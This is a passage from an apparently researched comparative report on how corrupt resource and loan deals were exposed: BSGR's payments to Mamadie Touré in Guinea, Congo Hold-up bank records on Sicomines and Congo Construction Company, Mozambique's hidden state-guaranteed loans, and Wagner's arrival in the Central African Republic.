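The Guinean committee received its own evidence, including Touré's statement, the FBI recordings, payment receipts and contracts. It held a hearing in December 2013, which BSGR declined to attend. In April 2014 the government cancelled the company's rights after the committee cited "sufficient certainty" of corrupt practices. The inquiry made much of the evidence public.

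According to ICIJ's profile, Touré admitted taking bribes to influence her husband, and in 2014 US authorities seized more than $1 million worth of property and restaurant equipment from her.

### What the Panama Papers added

The Panama Papers are about 11.5 million files from Mossack Fonseca, a firm that sold shell companies to banks, lawyers and wealth managers around the world. Most are emails, scanned documents and database records. An anonymous source gave them to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Newspapers in dozens of countries began publishing stories from the files together on 3 April 2016.

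There were too many files for anyone to read in order, so technicians first ran the scanned pages through software that turns pictures of text into searchable words. They then built an index so that a reporter could type a name and get every file containing it. They also loaded the firm's records of companies, shareholders and directors into a database that shows the links between them. Several hundred reporters used these tools through secure websites and posted what they found on a private forum. Sharing the work helped because a reporter who covers Guinea would see the significance of a name like Touré's, which means little to a reporter in Munich.

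A search only produces leads, so reporters compared the files with company registers, court papers or earlier leaks, confirmed they had the right person or company, and asked the people named for an explanation.

ICIJ returned to the files when Steinmetz went on trial in January 2021. The indictment mentioned a Swiss wealth manager, Albert Bilman. His emails in the files showed that in 2006 he had asked Mossack Fonseca to create a company called Matinda Partners, give Touré power of attorney over it and list a stand-in as its shareholder. Bilman told ICIJ that he had never communicated with BSGR. When ICIJ reminded him of a 2010 email in which he recalled speaking to an employee of Steinmetz's companies, he said he did not remember it.

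Similar company names also caused confusion. The Matinda in the trove was a British Virgin Islands company. A second company, with a similar name, signed the contracts with BSGR and Pentler, and a third Matinda, in Florida, owned half of one of Touré's houses. According to ICIJ's profile, the British Virgin Islands company stopped operating on 30 April 2010. By the arbitrators' dates, about $7.4 million of the $9.4 million reached Touré after that day, so most of the bribe money cannot have passed through the company while it was active.

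The Panama Papers added detail to a case that others had already built. In April 2013 Global Witness had named Mossack Fonseca as the firm that registered Pentler, and that August it reported that a BSGR director had set Pentler up. Bilman said that the authorities had interviewed him in 2013. By the time the Panama Papers came out, Cilins had been convicted and Guinea had cancelled the permits. The files showed who had arranged Touré's company and how they kept her name off the list of shareholders. They might also have started the case if anyone had been able to search them in 2006. Reporters in West Africa have since gone back to old leaks for stories that the first readers missed.

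### Forged contracts and a conspiracy

BSGR set out its main defence in its *Claimants' Reply*. It said that the 2007 and 2008 contracts with Touré were forgeries, that Pentler had dealt with her on its own account, and that she had little influence over Conté and was not a reliable witness. It also said that Condé had attacked the company for political reasons, with support from the financier George Soros, Rio Tinto and Vale.

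Two forensic examiners appointed by the arbitrators inspected the disputed papers and found no evidence that Pentler's February 2006 contract with Touré was forged. Much of the rest of the case would stand even without the 2007 and 2008 contracts, because it relies on bank transfers, Noy's email and the draft on the laptop. The sums also weaken the forgery claim, because the 2008 contract promised $4 million for Blocks 1 and 2, and the arbitrators found that $4 million went to Touré through Boutros. Even if a forger chose the figure later to fit the payments, BSGR would still have to explain them.

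The conspiracy claim was partly based on real grievances. According to the award, Rio Tinto should have given back half of its area when it renewed its permits in 2002 but never did, so Guinea had a lawful reason to take land from it. That could explain why Rio Tinto lost Blocks 1 and 2, but not why the company that got them was paying the president's wife.

According to IISD's *The ICSID Tribunal’s decision in BSG Resources v. Guinea* (2024), BSGR wanted a stricter standard of proof, but the arbitrators required only reasonable certainty because corruption is by nature hard to prove. They considered the warning signs together: payments to people with no relevant skills, missing background checks and attempts to destroy evidence. They refused to hear BSGR's claims on the ground that a tribunal cannot protect rights won through corruption. They also rejected Guinea's counterclaims because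 its own officials had taken part in the corruption.

Vale had already won a separate arbitration in London. The arbitrators found that BSGR had deceived Vale and awarded it about $2 billion (Perry 2019, *Award in Guinean bribery dispute made public*). The decision became public only because Vale filed it with an American court to collect the money.

A Geneva court convicted Steinmetz, Cilins and Merloni-Horemans on 22 January 2021 and sentenced Steinmetz to five years. The appeal court upheld the bribery convictions on 28 March 2023. It acquitted Steinmetz and Merloni-Horemans of forgery and cut Steinmetz's sentence to three years, half of it suspended, mainly because so much time had passed. Kitco's *UPDATE 2-Swiss court upholds corruption ruling against mining magnate Steinmetz* (2023) noted that he had not yet served any jail time.

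Switzerland's highest court upheld the convictions in March 2025, as Coyle (2025) reported on 4 April in *BSG resources boss sees Swiss bribery appeal rejected by top court*. It told Geneva to reconsider the order that Steinmetz pay 50 million Swiss francs. Swissinfo's *Swiss Federal Court upholds Beny Steinmetz’s bribery conviction* reports that he had sought a retrial using unpublished files leaked from the Israeli justice ministry's servers, which an Israeli journalist had passed on. He said the files showed that prosecutors had suppressed evidence in his favour. The court rejected the request, and he said he would go to the European Court of Human Rights.

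Guinea had already dropped its charges against Steinmetz in February 2019, and he gave up his remaining rights at Simandou, according to *Mining billionaire Steinmetz faces trial in Geneva over alleged bribery in Guinea*. Prosecutors in Geneva continued their case. Guinea's government had asked foreign prosecutors for help, but once they had the evidence, it could no longer settle the matter for them.

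### Almost seven years

| Date | Guinea |
|---|---|
| Start | By 20 February 2006: Pentler's contract with Touré |
| First public report of substance | 9 November 2012 at the earliest; 19 April 2013 with the contracts and sums |
| Documentary proof | About April 2014: evidence made public through the Guinean inquiry |
| Official finding | April 2014: the Guinean inquiry |

The exposure delay was six years and eight months if Global Witness's first call for answers counts as a report of substance, and seven years and two months if it does not. Nearly five of those years passed before Condé took office. His government then took less than two years to accuse BSGR in writing, although the permits, the mine site and the very large profit on the sale to Vale had been publicly visible since 2010.

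## Democratic Republic of Congo: a bank's leaked records and the Sicomines minerals deal

In the Democratic Republic of Congo, someone copied the records of a whole bank, whereas investigators in the Guinea case had to reconstruct the bribes from contracts, invoices and a list in an email. The bank, BGFIBank DRC, was the Congolese branch of a Gabonese banking group. President Joseph Kabila's foster-brother, Francis Selemani, ran it, and Kabila's sister owned 40% of it, according to the BBC's *DR Congo data leak*.

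The records reached The Sentry, an American group that investigates corruption linked to conflict. Its report *The Backchannel* (2021) alleges that Chinese state companies used a shell company with accounts at the bank to pay tens of millions of dollars to Kabila's family and associates. It says the state companies secured and kept access to some of Congo's richest copper and cobalt deposits in return. Neither Kabila nor the companies behind the minerals deal answered The Sentry's questions.

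### Roads for copper

The deal itself was public from the start. In 2007 Kabila's government announced that two Chinese state-owned builders, China Railway Group (CREC) and Sinohydro, would build roads, railways, hospitals and universities in exchange for millions of tons of copper and cobalt. The Export-Import Bank of China would lend the money, and profits from a new mine would repay it. An April 2008 agreement set the terms for Sicomines, the joint venture that would run the mine. Chinese companies own 68% of Sicomines, and Congo's state mining company, Gécamines, owns 32%.

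Under the 2008 agreement, Congo also had to promise to cover any shortfall if the mine earned too little. The International Monetary Fund objected because Congo was asking other lenders to forgive its debts while taking on $9 billion of new ones. In 2009 CREC agreed to drop the guarantee, and the two sides cancelled part of the construction programme, which cut the debt to $3 billion. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $3.003 billion buyer's credit loan for multiple infrastructure projects* records a 25-year loan, with a ten-year grace period, secured on Sicomines' profits.

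People therefore argued about the bargain long before the leak. In 2011 the opposition leader Étienne Tshisekedi complained that the government had negotiated it without telling parliament. Some terms were also secret. The two sides did not publish a fourth amendment, signed in July 2017, which gave more time to repay the loans. But none of this showed that Kabila's circle had got anything for itself.

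The Chinese companies needed favours. Without the guarantee, they carried most of the risk. Congo's lawmakers did not pass the tax exemptions promised in the original agreements until February 2014. The mine produced its first ore in late 2015, but it needed a dam at Busanga to supply enough electricity for full output. The companies also relied heavily on their relationship with Kabila, whose last term was due to end in December 2016.

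### A construction company that built nothing

Du Wei, a Chinese businessman and scholar, wrote about how Chinese companies could protect themselves from political risk in Africa. He says he was secretary general of Sicomines from 2009 to 2012. He then advised the Congolese government office that oversaw the deal. In December 2012 he set up Congo Construction Company (CCC), and Selemani personally opened its account at BGFIBank. The account shows no construction work or legitimate business income.

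About $65 million had passed through CCC by 2018. The Sentry traced at least $31 million to people and companies directly linked to Kabila, and $8 million mainly to his family's business partners. Another $21 million, mostly in cash, went to people it could not identify. Du's own accounts received more than $2 million, and the rest went on bank fees and a loan.

The Sentry gives a higher headline figure of $55 million, which it says CCC received from foreign sources, apparently for Kabila and his entourage. The evidence is strongest for the $25 million that Sicomines sent in three payments in 2016, because the transfers name Sicomines as the payer. It is weaker for the $18 million that came in 2013 from four British Virgin Islands companies whose owners are unknown. The Sentry links those companies to CREC because the Hong Kong corporate services office that set them up later set up a company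 for CREC. Such offices work for many clients, so using the same one is weak evidence of a connection.

### Eight million dollars in June 2016

In early June 2016 CREC and Sinohydro agreed with the government to finance the Busanga dam. Days later, Sicomines sent CCC about $8 million.

| Date in 2016 | Movement of money | Record | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | About $8 million from Sicomines to CCC, through Citibank in New York | Message between the banks | What the "contract costs" on the transfer were |
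| 13 June | $7.5 million from CCC to Sud Oil | Account statements | What CCC was buying, since the stated reason was "petroleum products" |
| 13 June | $5.8 million from Sud Oil to Kwanza Capital | Account statements | Why Sud Oil paid |
| 21 June | Kwanza Capital repays a €5 million loan from BGFIBank | Kwanza's euro account | Why Kwanza had borrowed the money for someone else |
| February and March | The borrowed money goes to SZTC, a Chinese-owned builder, whose accountant withdraws $5.3 million in cash | SZTC's account | Who got the cash |

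The last row has an earlier date because the June money covered a shortfall that the loan had left. Du moved the remaining half a million dollars to accounts in his own name in Hong Kong and Congo.

The bank records don't show why any of these companies mattered. Company papers showed that Kabila's sister and Selemani's wife owned Sud Oil, which had sold its fuel distribution business and had its headquarters in a garage. Selemani was one of the people who controlled Kwanza Capital, a kind of private investment bank. At about this time, SZTC was building a commercial complex in the mining city of Lubumbashi. Kabila later attended the opening, but nobody has shown that the cash paid for the complex. SZTC told The Sentry that it didn't know Du, but it didn't directly answer questions about CCC.

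The Sentry also cites no document in which Sicomines promises money in return for a favour. Its case depends partly on timing. A second payment, of $9 million, arrived on 29 August, days before the final contract for the dam, and a third, of $8 million, followed in September. Timing alone would be weak evidence, because a project this size reaches some milestone every few months. But the bank's own auditors looked for a contract that would explain the payments and couldn't find one.

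The dam offers a more direct connection, because its founding papers gave 15% of the venture to Congo Management, a company whose director, Claudine Paony, worked for the government office that oversaw the Sicomines deal. CCC paid Congo Management nearly half a million dollars out of the September money. The company registry shows the stake and the bank records show the payment, and either alone would look much less suspicious.

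Some recipients are harder to identify. A "Mr. Kitenge" cashed a CCC cheque for $1.2 million that September. The Sentry points out that Henri Kitenge was chief of staff to Kabila's wife, but the shared surname doesn't prove that they are the same person.

### What bank records add to a company register

Researchers had known for years that the Kabilas owned a great deal. Congo Research Group (2022) recalls that its earlier work had linked the family to more than 80 companies, with diamond concessions, farmland and shares in the largest mobile phone company, but could not establish what these were worth or prove any crime beyond conflicts of interest. The Sentry's *Covert Capital* (2019) had already reported that Kwanza Capital and its allies sought control of banks holding about 28% of the country's banking sector. It noted that politicians' relatives could legally own banks in Congo.

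The leaked accounts showed what the companies did with their money. Sud Oil, for example, had received nearly $86 million in public funds, according to the BBC. A company register could not have shown this, because it records who owns a company and sometimes its stated business.

Bank records can also be false. GI ACE's *Inside the Congo Hold Up* (2025), a briefing based on dozens of news stories from the leak, describes fictitious loans, forged trade documents and internal bank accounts used as slush funds. Another trick was to record a transfer as a cash withdrawal and a cash deposit. On 12 February 2013, the records showed a cash withdrawal of $4.26 million from CCC's account and a cash deposit of the same amount into the account of the government office overseeing Sicomines. That day, a manager had emailed a colleague to take exactly that sum from one account and credit it to the other.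 The Sentry concluded that the banknotes probably never left the vault. The manager said he did not recall the email and that he had followed the rules.

The office needed the money to repay a $14 million loan from BGFIBank. Most of that loan had gone to businesses linked to Kabila, including about $7 million to clear a debt owed by a farming company that he and his children later took over.

Withdrawals of real cash are harder to trace because, once the banknotes leave the bank, the account records show only who signed for them. The largest leak of bank records in Africa therefore still left $21 million unexplained.

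### The auditor's emails

In October 2016 the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* published documents from Jean-Jacques Lumumba, a former credit official at BGFIBank DRC who had left for Europe. The documents concerned other deals, including payments of central bank money to EGAL, a food importer. Reporters later put the amount diverted to EGAL at $43 million. The Platform to Protect Whistleblowers in Africa (PPLAAF), which gives whistleblowers legal help, published *The Lumumba Papers* on its website.

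Lumumba's documents did not reveal CCC, but press stories about the bank led indirectly to better evidence. In April 2018 the bank's chief internal auditor, Yvon Douhore, told Selemani that repeated media revelations were a major reason to examine clients connected to the bank's managers. Douhore found at least 28 such clients. He questioned CCC's invoices and reported that $8 million from Sicomines had arrived, justified by a contract that did not seem to exist. His team rated the bank "unacceptable".

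The bank replaced Selemani that May. In June it froze CCC's accounts because, Daily Maverick reported, CCC's file lacked key documents. According to the leaked emails, Du sat in the new managing director's office in July while the director processed a $3 million cash withdrawal despite the freeze. The accounts were empty by early July. The director denied any illegal or improper act and said he had no links to Du.

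Douhore's emails later became some of the best evidence in the leak because he worked in the building, had searched for the contract and had written down that he couldn't find it. A reporter with only CCC's statement, which labelled a payment "contract costs", might have assumed that a contract existed.

PPLAAF and the French news site Mediapart obtained millions of the bank's documents from a source they have not named. They shared the documents with news organisations in the European Investigative Collaborations network and with research groups including The Sentry. The partners began publishing in November 2021 under the name Congo Hold-up. European Investigative Collaborations' *Congo Hold-up*, the project's index, also lists stories on the electoral commission's budget and on a port company that belonged to Kabila.

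### Sentenced to death for a different leak

Two other Congolese whistleblowers, Gradi Koko and Navy Malela, are often mentioned alongside the BGFIBank case, but they worked at Afriland First Bank. They gave PPLAAF and Global Witness information for a July 2020 report alleging that the Israeli mining magnate Dan Gertler had used that bank to evade American sanctions. Gertler and the bank denied it.

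In September 2020 a court in Kinshasa sentenced both men to death in their absence. They were in Europe, and the sentences became public only in February 2021, nine months before the first Congo Hold-up stories. By then, anyone with access to Congolese bank records had seen that a court might impose a death sentence for leaking them, and that leaving the country first could save a whistleblower's life but could mean never going home.

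Several people spoke to The Sentry about Kabila's finances anonymously because they feared reprisals. One described a meeting at the bank in 2017 where Du said he could produce invoices on the letterhead of many companies. An unnamed source is weak evidence, but the bank's files contain an invoice that fits this account. It was supposedly from CCC, but it misspelled CCC's name, had a pasted signature and was dated about two weeks before CCC existed.

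### Nearly nine years

| Date | Congo |
|---|---|
| Start | By February 2013, on The Sentry's account: the first offshore transfers to CCC |
| First public report of substance | November 2021: *The Backchannel* |
| Documentary proof | November 2021 for the payments; the bargain behind them is an inference |
| Official finding | None identified on the payments |

Exposure took about eight years and nine months, or five years and five months if counted from the first 2016 payment by Sicomines itself. The later starting date is better supported.

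Bankers abroad had become suspicious much earlier. In May 2014 a compliance officer at BGFIBank's Paris affiliate stopped a $1 million payment to CCC and asked what it was for. He released it after 48 hours with a warning. In early 2016 Commerzbank in Germany and FIMBank in Malta questioned transfers from a toll-road company that paid CCC regularly. BGFIBank sent FIMBank the misdated invoice. FIMBank then asked for the contract and received another apparent forgery. It cancelled the transfer because the reply had come too late.

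The toll company's transfers stopped after questions were raised in 2016, but Commerzbank had already processed nearly $8 million of them. Within months, Sicomines was sending much larger sums to CCC through Citibank. Client confidentiality kept the banks' suspicions from the public. Citibank and Commerzbank declined to discuss particular transfers and defended their controls.

In 2018 China Molybdenum, a large mining group listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, publicly disclosed that it had bought the shell company CCC for $40 million. By then CCC held a phosphate mining permit obtained from a company linked to Kabila. In its English-language filings, China Molybdenum described CCC as a niobium business. Investors could see the name and the price, but without the bank records they had no reason to connect CCC with the president. China Molybdenum later confirmed to The Sentry that it had bought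 CCC from a company owned by Du.

### Replies, an audit and a larger contract

Sicomines, its Chinese shareholders and Du did not respond to The Sentry. BGFIBank DRC did not answer The Sentry's detailed questions either, although it said in 2019 that it took compliance "very seriously" and had made improvements. Cong Maohuai, an associate of Du's whose company paid CCC $2.6 million, said that the payments were for gravel, but CCC's accounts show no purchase of gravel.

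Guy Loando, a lawyer who had owned 20% of CCC until 2017, said he held the shares only because the law required two shareholders, and that he knew nothing about the company's banking. The law had changed around the time CCC was founded. When the leak came out, Loando was a minister under Kabila's successor, Félix Tshisekedi. Guinea's new president had good reason to expose his predecessor's deal, but Tshisekedi had governed in coalition with Kabila's camp until 2020.

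Tshisekedi's government challenged the contract. It announced an investigation soon after the first Congo Hold-up stories, and in February 2023 the state's financial inspectors published an audit of Sicomines. They put the Chinese partners' gains at close to $10 billion and the infrastructure Congo had received at $822 million, and demanded another $17 billion of investment. The Chinese embassy called the audit prejudiced. In 2024 a fifth amendment raised the infrastructure commitment from $3 billion to at least $7 billion, according to a company account in allAfrica's *La Sicomines dévoile les prouesses d'une vision réformatrice au service du développement*.

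The inspectors complained that Congo had got too little for its minerals, which could be true whether or not anyone took a bribe. The new contract did not resolve the bribery question either. Tshisekedi had wanted better terms before the leak, so it is hard to say how much the bank records contributed to the extra $4 billion.

In September 2025 a Congolese military court sentenced Kabila to death in his absence for treason and war crimes, over his alleged support for the M23 rebels in the east. He had denied wrongdoing and said the courts were political. The case was not about the bank. No court is known to have ruled on CCC's payments, so The Sentry's account of bribery remains an allegation, although the transfers themselves are among the best documented in any of these cases.

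## Mozambique: state-guaranteed loans hidden from parliament and lenders

The Congolese state dropped its guarantee of the Sicomines loans after the IMF objected. A few years later, Mozambique's government guaranteed about $2 billion of loans to three companies and hid more than half of that from the IMF. The hidden loans came to light when the government struggled to repay the one loan that was public.

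### Three companies and one signature

In 2013 and 2014, three new state-owned companies ordered boats, radar stations and shipyards from Privinvest, a shipbuilding group led by the French-Lebanese businessman Iskandar Safa. António Carlos do Rosário, a senior officer in Mozambique's security service, SISE, chaired all three.

| Company | Stated purpose | Amount borrowed | Lead bank | First state guarantee | When the loan became public |
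|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProIndicus | Guarding the coast and offshore gas | $622 million | Credit Suisse | February 2013 | April 2016 |
| EMATUM | Tuna fishing | $850 million | Credit Suisse | August 2013 | 2013 |
| MAM | Shipyards and repairs | $535 million | VTB Capital, part of a Russian group | May 2014 | April 2016 |

The loan amounts come from *Independent audit related to loans contracted by ProIndicus S.A* (2017), the published summary of an investigation by the corporate intelligence firm Kroll. The banks deducted $199.7 million in fees, much of which they passed on to investors who bought the debt, and sent the other $1.8 billion to Privinvest's accounts in the United Arab Emirates rather than to the three companies.

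The companies had almost no income, so the lenders relied on the state's promise to repay. When a banker at VTB's Austrian affiliate asked for valuations, a colleague in London replied that none existed and that the emphasis should be on the guarantee. The finance minister, Manuel Chang, signed every guarantee. Together, the guarantees far exceeded the limits in the budget laws, and parliament had no say in them. The people requesting the guarantees warned the officials approving them not to involve anyone else. Kroll, which withheld names, reported that the signatory admitted knowingly breaking the budget laws and said SISE had persuaded him on grounds of national security. A London court later found that Privinvest had also bribed Chang. Privinvest denied bribing him.

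### Questions that stayed inside the banks

The EMATUM loan was public because the banks sold it to investors as notes, which became known as "tuna bonds". Banks and other lenders held the ProIndicus and MAM loans privately. By early 2016 more than ten banks held part of the ProIndicus loan. But a bank that buys part of a loan has no general duty to announce it, and may not realise that the IMF doesn't know about the loan.

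The High Court's judgment in *The Republic of Mozambique v. Credit Suisse International and others* (2024) put the lenders' own emails on the record. During the talks on the MAM loan, one participant asked for a clause requiring formal notice to the IMF before any money moved. He was told that Mozambique had already approved the documents and that almost nothing could change. According to a finance ministry document that Kroll saw, Credit Suisse had set a similar condition for its own lending, but the document suggested that this had been "overcome".

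Privinvest was due to pay $75 million to Palomar, a firm partly owned by Safa and his brother. In May 2014 a manager who vetted clients at VTB Capital asked why Palomar was earning a fee on the MAM loan. He wanted reassurance that the money would not be used for bribes, but suggested a conversation "rather than put anything in writing to the front office". VTB obtained written confirmation that Palomar obeyed anti-bribery laws.

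In March 2015 the treasury's director, Isaltina Lucas, warned the new finance minister, Adriano Maleiane, that nobody had told the IMF about ProIndicus and that the government could be considered to have given false information. That August the IMF's representative in Maputo asked two VTB bankers whether they had done other deals in the country, and they chose not to mention ProIndicus or MAM.

### A bond that tuna could not repay

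EMATUM's planners had expected fishing to bring in $224 million a year by the end of 2016. In 2014 the company sold $14,268 worth of fish, at a loss. The audited accounts said Privinvest had advanced the $51.8 million for that year's interest payments, but SISE had supplied it. The money went through a bank account missing from EMATUM's books.

In June 2015, three months before a $103.3 million payment was due, Maleiane announced that the government needed to change the loan's repayment terms, and Standard & Poor's cut the country's credit rating. The government made the September payment by selling treasury bills. It then prepared to swap the remaining $697 million of notes for government bonds due in 2023.

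The swap needed investors' consent, and the offer document had to show how much Mozambique owed. In January 2016 an Ernst & Young accountant in Mozambique emailed VTB's Roberto Petz, making clear that the government's figures for guaranteed debt left out the ProIndicus and MAM loans. Petz told a colleague that the government wanted to keep the loans secret for national security reasons and would fund the repayments through "creative budgeting", and the colleague replied that they were "scared to ask" what that meant.

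The next day Petz told do Rosário that no bank or law firm would put its name to the swap unless the full debt total was disclosed, and that hiding it could be a crime. He added that investors did not need to know the two companies' names.

Even this warning did not lead to an accurate figure. Three days later, VTB advised that the IMF's published total already seemed to include the two loans. A banker had concluded this by working backwards from the IMF's numbers, using calculations the judge later called "badly wrong". In March a treasury official, Adriano Ubisse, signed a letter stating that the IMF's figures were complete. In court he denied having known this was untrue, and said the banks had been giving officials many documents to sign. Maleiane presented the swap to investors in London and New York in mid-March.

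On 3 April 2016 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Credit Suisse and VTB had failed to tell EMATUM's noteholders about the ProIndicus loan. The swap closed three days later anyway. The restructuring had brought accountants, lawyers and more bankers into contact with the undisclosed loans. This made a leak more likely, but it does not show how the newspaper got the story.

### The IMF stops lending

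According to the High Court, the IMF publicly suspended funding on 15 April. The IMF also cancelled a visit to review its programmes, which included a loan facility of about $283 million. Africanews' *Mozambique takes steps to repair damaged IMF ties* (2016) reports that Maleiane at first spoke only of "some confusion". The following week the prime minister went to Washington and confirmed the guarantees to the IMF's head, Christine Lagarde. The World Bank suspended its budget support on 27 April, Britain said the next day that it would do the same, and the main group of donors followed in early May.

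The IMF's *Key Facts on Fund's Engagement with Mozambique* put the undisclosed borrowing at $1.4 billion, about a tenth of the country's annual output. The ProIndicus and MAM loans account for about $1.16 billion, so the total must include other debts. The IMF's board later ruled that Mozambique had misreported its borrowing. By September 2016, the currency had fallen about 40% since the start of the year and inflation had reached 21% (IMF 2016). Commodity prices had also dropped, so the hidden loans were not the only cause.

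That month the government agreed to an independent audit, as the IMF had asked.

### What the auditors could not find out

The Swedish embassy hired Kroll, and Mozambique's public prosecutor directed the audit. Kroll could not compel anyone to cooperate. Do Rosário, who appears in its report as "Person A", repeatedly told the auditors that information about spending was classified. The auditors got most of the loan papers from the banks and got contracts from Privinvest.

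Kroll used these to establish how much the banks had deducted and where they had sent the rest. It found most of ProIndicus's equipment in Mozambique, but the boats lacked trained crews and a working satellite link. The three companies had negligible revenue, although their plans had forecast $2.3 billion by December 2016.

Kroll could not establish what the equipment was worth, but its expert valued a selection of boats and aircraft at $713 million less than Privinvest had invoiced. The invoices included six light aircraft at $7.9 million each. Kroll put the list price at about $135,000 and allowed $600,000 more per plane for cameras and radar. The expert's estimate could be wrong, but MAM itself priced the vessels at $535.5 million in its business plan, less than half the $1.17 billion on the invoices.

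Kroll also could not account for $500 million of the EMATUM loan. Do Rosário said the money had paid for military equipment, and he produced an unsigned letter, supposedly from the defence minister. The minister refused to sign it and denied knowing about the equipment. Privinvest said it had delivered what the contract required and that this included no weapons. The finance ministry had moved $500 million of the debt into the national budget as maritime security spending, but could not tell Kroll what the equipment was.

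About $647 million of the $713 million price gap concerns EMATUM's vessels, so the gap probably overlaps with the $500 million and the two sums shouldn't be added together. CIP (2018), a Mozambican anti-corruption group, called the $713 million a "diversion" through over-invoicing. But Kroll said that documents it had not received might explain the difference, since Privinvest's prices could include training, maintenance and a margin for working in a risky market.

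### Different courts, different questions

American prosecutors took up the case because investors in the United States had bought some of the debt. In 2019 a New York jury acquitted Jean Boustani, the Privinvest executive who had negotiated the projects. He admitted paying Mozambican officials millions of dollars but called the payments legitimate fees. TRT World's *US court acquits main defendant in Mozambique debt scandal* notes that he was on trial for conspiring to defraud investors, so the jury did not have to decide whether he had bribed anyone.

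Chang also faced American fraud and money-laundering charges, but a different jury convicted him in August 2024. South African police had arrested him in December 2018, and he was extradited in July 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Finance Minister Of Mozambique Sentenced to 102 Months’ Imprisonment* says the judge also ordered him to forfeit $7 million, the amount prosecutors said he had received in bribes. The judge planned to recommend credit for the roughly six years Chang had already spent in custody, according to Cyprus Mail's *Mozambique ex-finance minister sentenced in US to 8.5 years in prison* (2025).

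Fortune (2024) reported that Mozambican courts had convicted at least ten people, including Ndambi Guebuza, whose father was president when Chang signed the guarantees. Daily Maverick's *Pam Golding, SA lawyers* (2026) describes a 2022 judgment in which the Maputo City Court found that Privinvest had paid Guebuza's bribes directly into the accounts of a South African estate agency and a law firm. BSGR had routed its Guinean deal through a shell company, but Privinvest apparently did not use one for these payments. The estate agency, Pam Golding, denied wrongdoing and said an official investigation had found that it followed the rules.

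Mozambique also sued in London. Credit Suisse and several other lenders settled in October 2023, just before the trial, and VTB and a Portuguese bank settled in June 2024. The settlements reduced what Mozambique owed, but because of them the court never ruled on the banks' liability.

The case against Privinvest continued, and in July 2024 the judge found that it had bribed Chang. Claims Journal's *Shipbuilder Privinvest Refused Permission to Appeal UK Lawsuit Win* (2024) reports that the judge awarded Mozambique just over $825 million, plus cover for the $1.5 billion it owed lenders and bondholders, less about $420 million it had already recovered.

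Privinvest argued that Chang would have signed anyway because his colleagues and political leaders supported the projects. The judge rejected this argument when he refused permission to appeal in the High Court's *The Republic of Mozambique v Credit Suisse International & Ors* (2024). He accepted that other officials had backed the projects, but said the budget laws were an obstacle to signing and only the promised money was enough to explain why Chang signed. Privinvest also complained that Mozambique had failed to disclose documents. The judge agreed and drew some inferences against Mozambique, but thought the trial had still been fair.

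The Court of Appeal found that Privinvest's arguments had a real prospect of success and gave it permission to appeal in April 2025, but never heard the full appeal. Peters & Peters' *‘Tuna Bonds’ Appeal Successfully Struck Out* (2026), a statement by Mozambique's lawyers, says the court struck it out in May 2026 because Privinvest had not met the financial security terms. The judgment is final against the companies, although no higher court has reviewed its reasoning. Safa died in January 2024, and in October 2026 the Court of Appeal let Mozambique pursue his widow for compensation, according to The National's *Lebanese widow can be pursued for husband's role in $2bn corruption scandal* (2026).

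### Three years for the debt, almost six for the bribes

| Date | Hidden loans | Bribes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 28 February 2013: the first guarantee | By 28 February 2013, on the High Court's findings |
| First public report of substance | 3 April 2016: the *Wall Street Journal* | End of 2018: corruption allegations against Chang |
| Documentary proof | June 2017: Kroll's summary | July 2024 at the latest: payment records in the London judgment |
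| Official finding | November 2016: a parliamentary inquiry | 2022: the Maputo City Court |

The secret debt became public after three years and one month. The exposure delay was longer, about five years and ten months, because it runs until the first substantive report, which has to include what the rulers received.

When a covert deal depends on outside credit, creditors ask questions about it. In Mozambique they did so from the beginning, but those who had already lent stood to lose if the answers frightened everyone else. The secret became much harder to keep once the government also needed the consent of bondholders, who were legally entitled to a full account of its debts. The IMF could then force an official admission because the government needed IMF money too.

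This would not have happened if the government had kept up its payments. A VTB banker reported in 2014 that the finance ministry expected gas income to free it from the IMF and donors within a few years. If the gas money had arrived in time, the ministry might have repaid all three loans without a restructuring. Creditors are also less likely to expose a deal when a single lender keeps the whole loan and has political reasons to be patient, or when the country does not depend on the IMF or donors. If an outside actor funds the deal with its own cash, there are no creditors to expose it.

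Even creditors who ask questions mostly want to know whether they will be repaid. The bondholders needed to know how much Mozambique owed, and an accurate prospectus could have included that without mentioning the payments to Chang.

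## Central African Republic: the Wagner Group's mines and guards

Since 2018 the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation founded by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, has provided armed protection to Faustin-Archange Touadéra, president of the Central African Republic. Investigators say he pays for it largely in gold, diamonds and timber. The deal, which no lender financed, has helped keep him in power. The guards were visible in the capital, Bangui, within months, but investigators needed years to work out who was behind the mines, and nobody has published the price of the protection.

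The bargaining began in October 2017 in Sochi, where a Central African delegation met Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov. The Sentry's *Architects of Terror* (2023), which draws partly on minutes published by the news site Mondafrique, reports that the two sides discussed political support, security and mining, as well as details such as how to set up a mining company, move money and clear customs. They also considered disguising armed men as employees of security companies. A month later, Sewa Security Services was set up in Bangui. The Sentry describes it as the legal channel for Wagner's deployment.

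### Instructors, armed and unarmed

The two governments announced part of the exchange. The country had been under a UN arms embargo since 2013, so in January 2018 Russia notified the Security Council's sanctions committee before flying in weapons, five military instructors and 170 civilian instructors. That August, a UN photographer took pictures of men with Sewa logos guarding Touadéra at an Independence Day ceremony.

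Neither government said who commanded the civilian instructors. According to The Sentry, they were Wagner personnel. The Wagner representative who coordinated them told UN experts that Russia's defence ministry had recruited them from an association of former officers.

Russia also told the experts that there were never more than 550 instructors. Leaked internal documents obtained by *Le Monde* put Wagner's strength at about 210 people on seven sites in July 2018 and nearly 1,500 on 47 sites in September 2021, according to *Malicious Markets* (Dukhan and de Koning, 2026), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a Geneva research organisation. The Sentry estimated about 2,600 at the end of 2021.

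Russia insisted that the instructors were unarmed and only trained, transported and advised the national army. But Dukhan and de Koning report that Russian representatives acknowledged to the UN experts that the instructors' personal weapons came from shipments meant for that army. The experts' report, sent to the Security Council with the *Letter dated 25 June 2021 from the Panel of Experts* (2021), describes instructors who "often led rather than followed" the army into towns and villages.

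Central African officials spoke for years of "Russian civilian instructors". The Sentry calls this a wilful denial that Wagner was there. Prigozhin denied any connection with Wagner until September 2022, when he said he had founded it.

### Three deaths near Sibut

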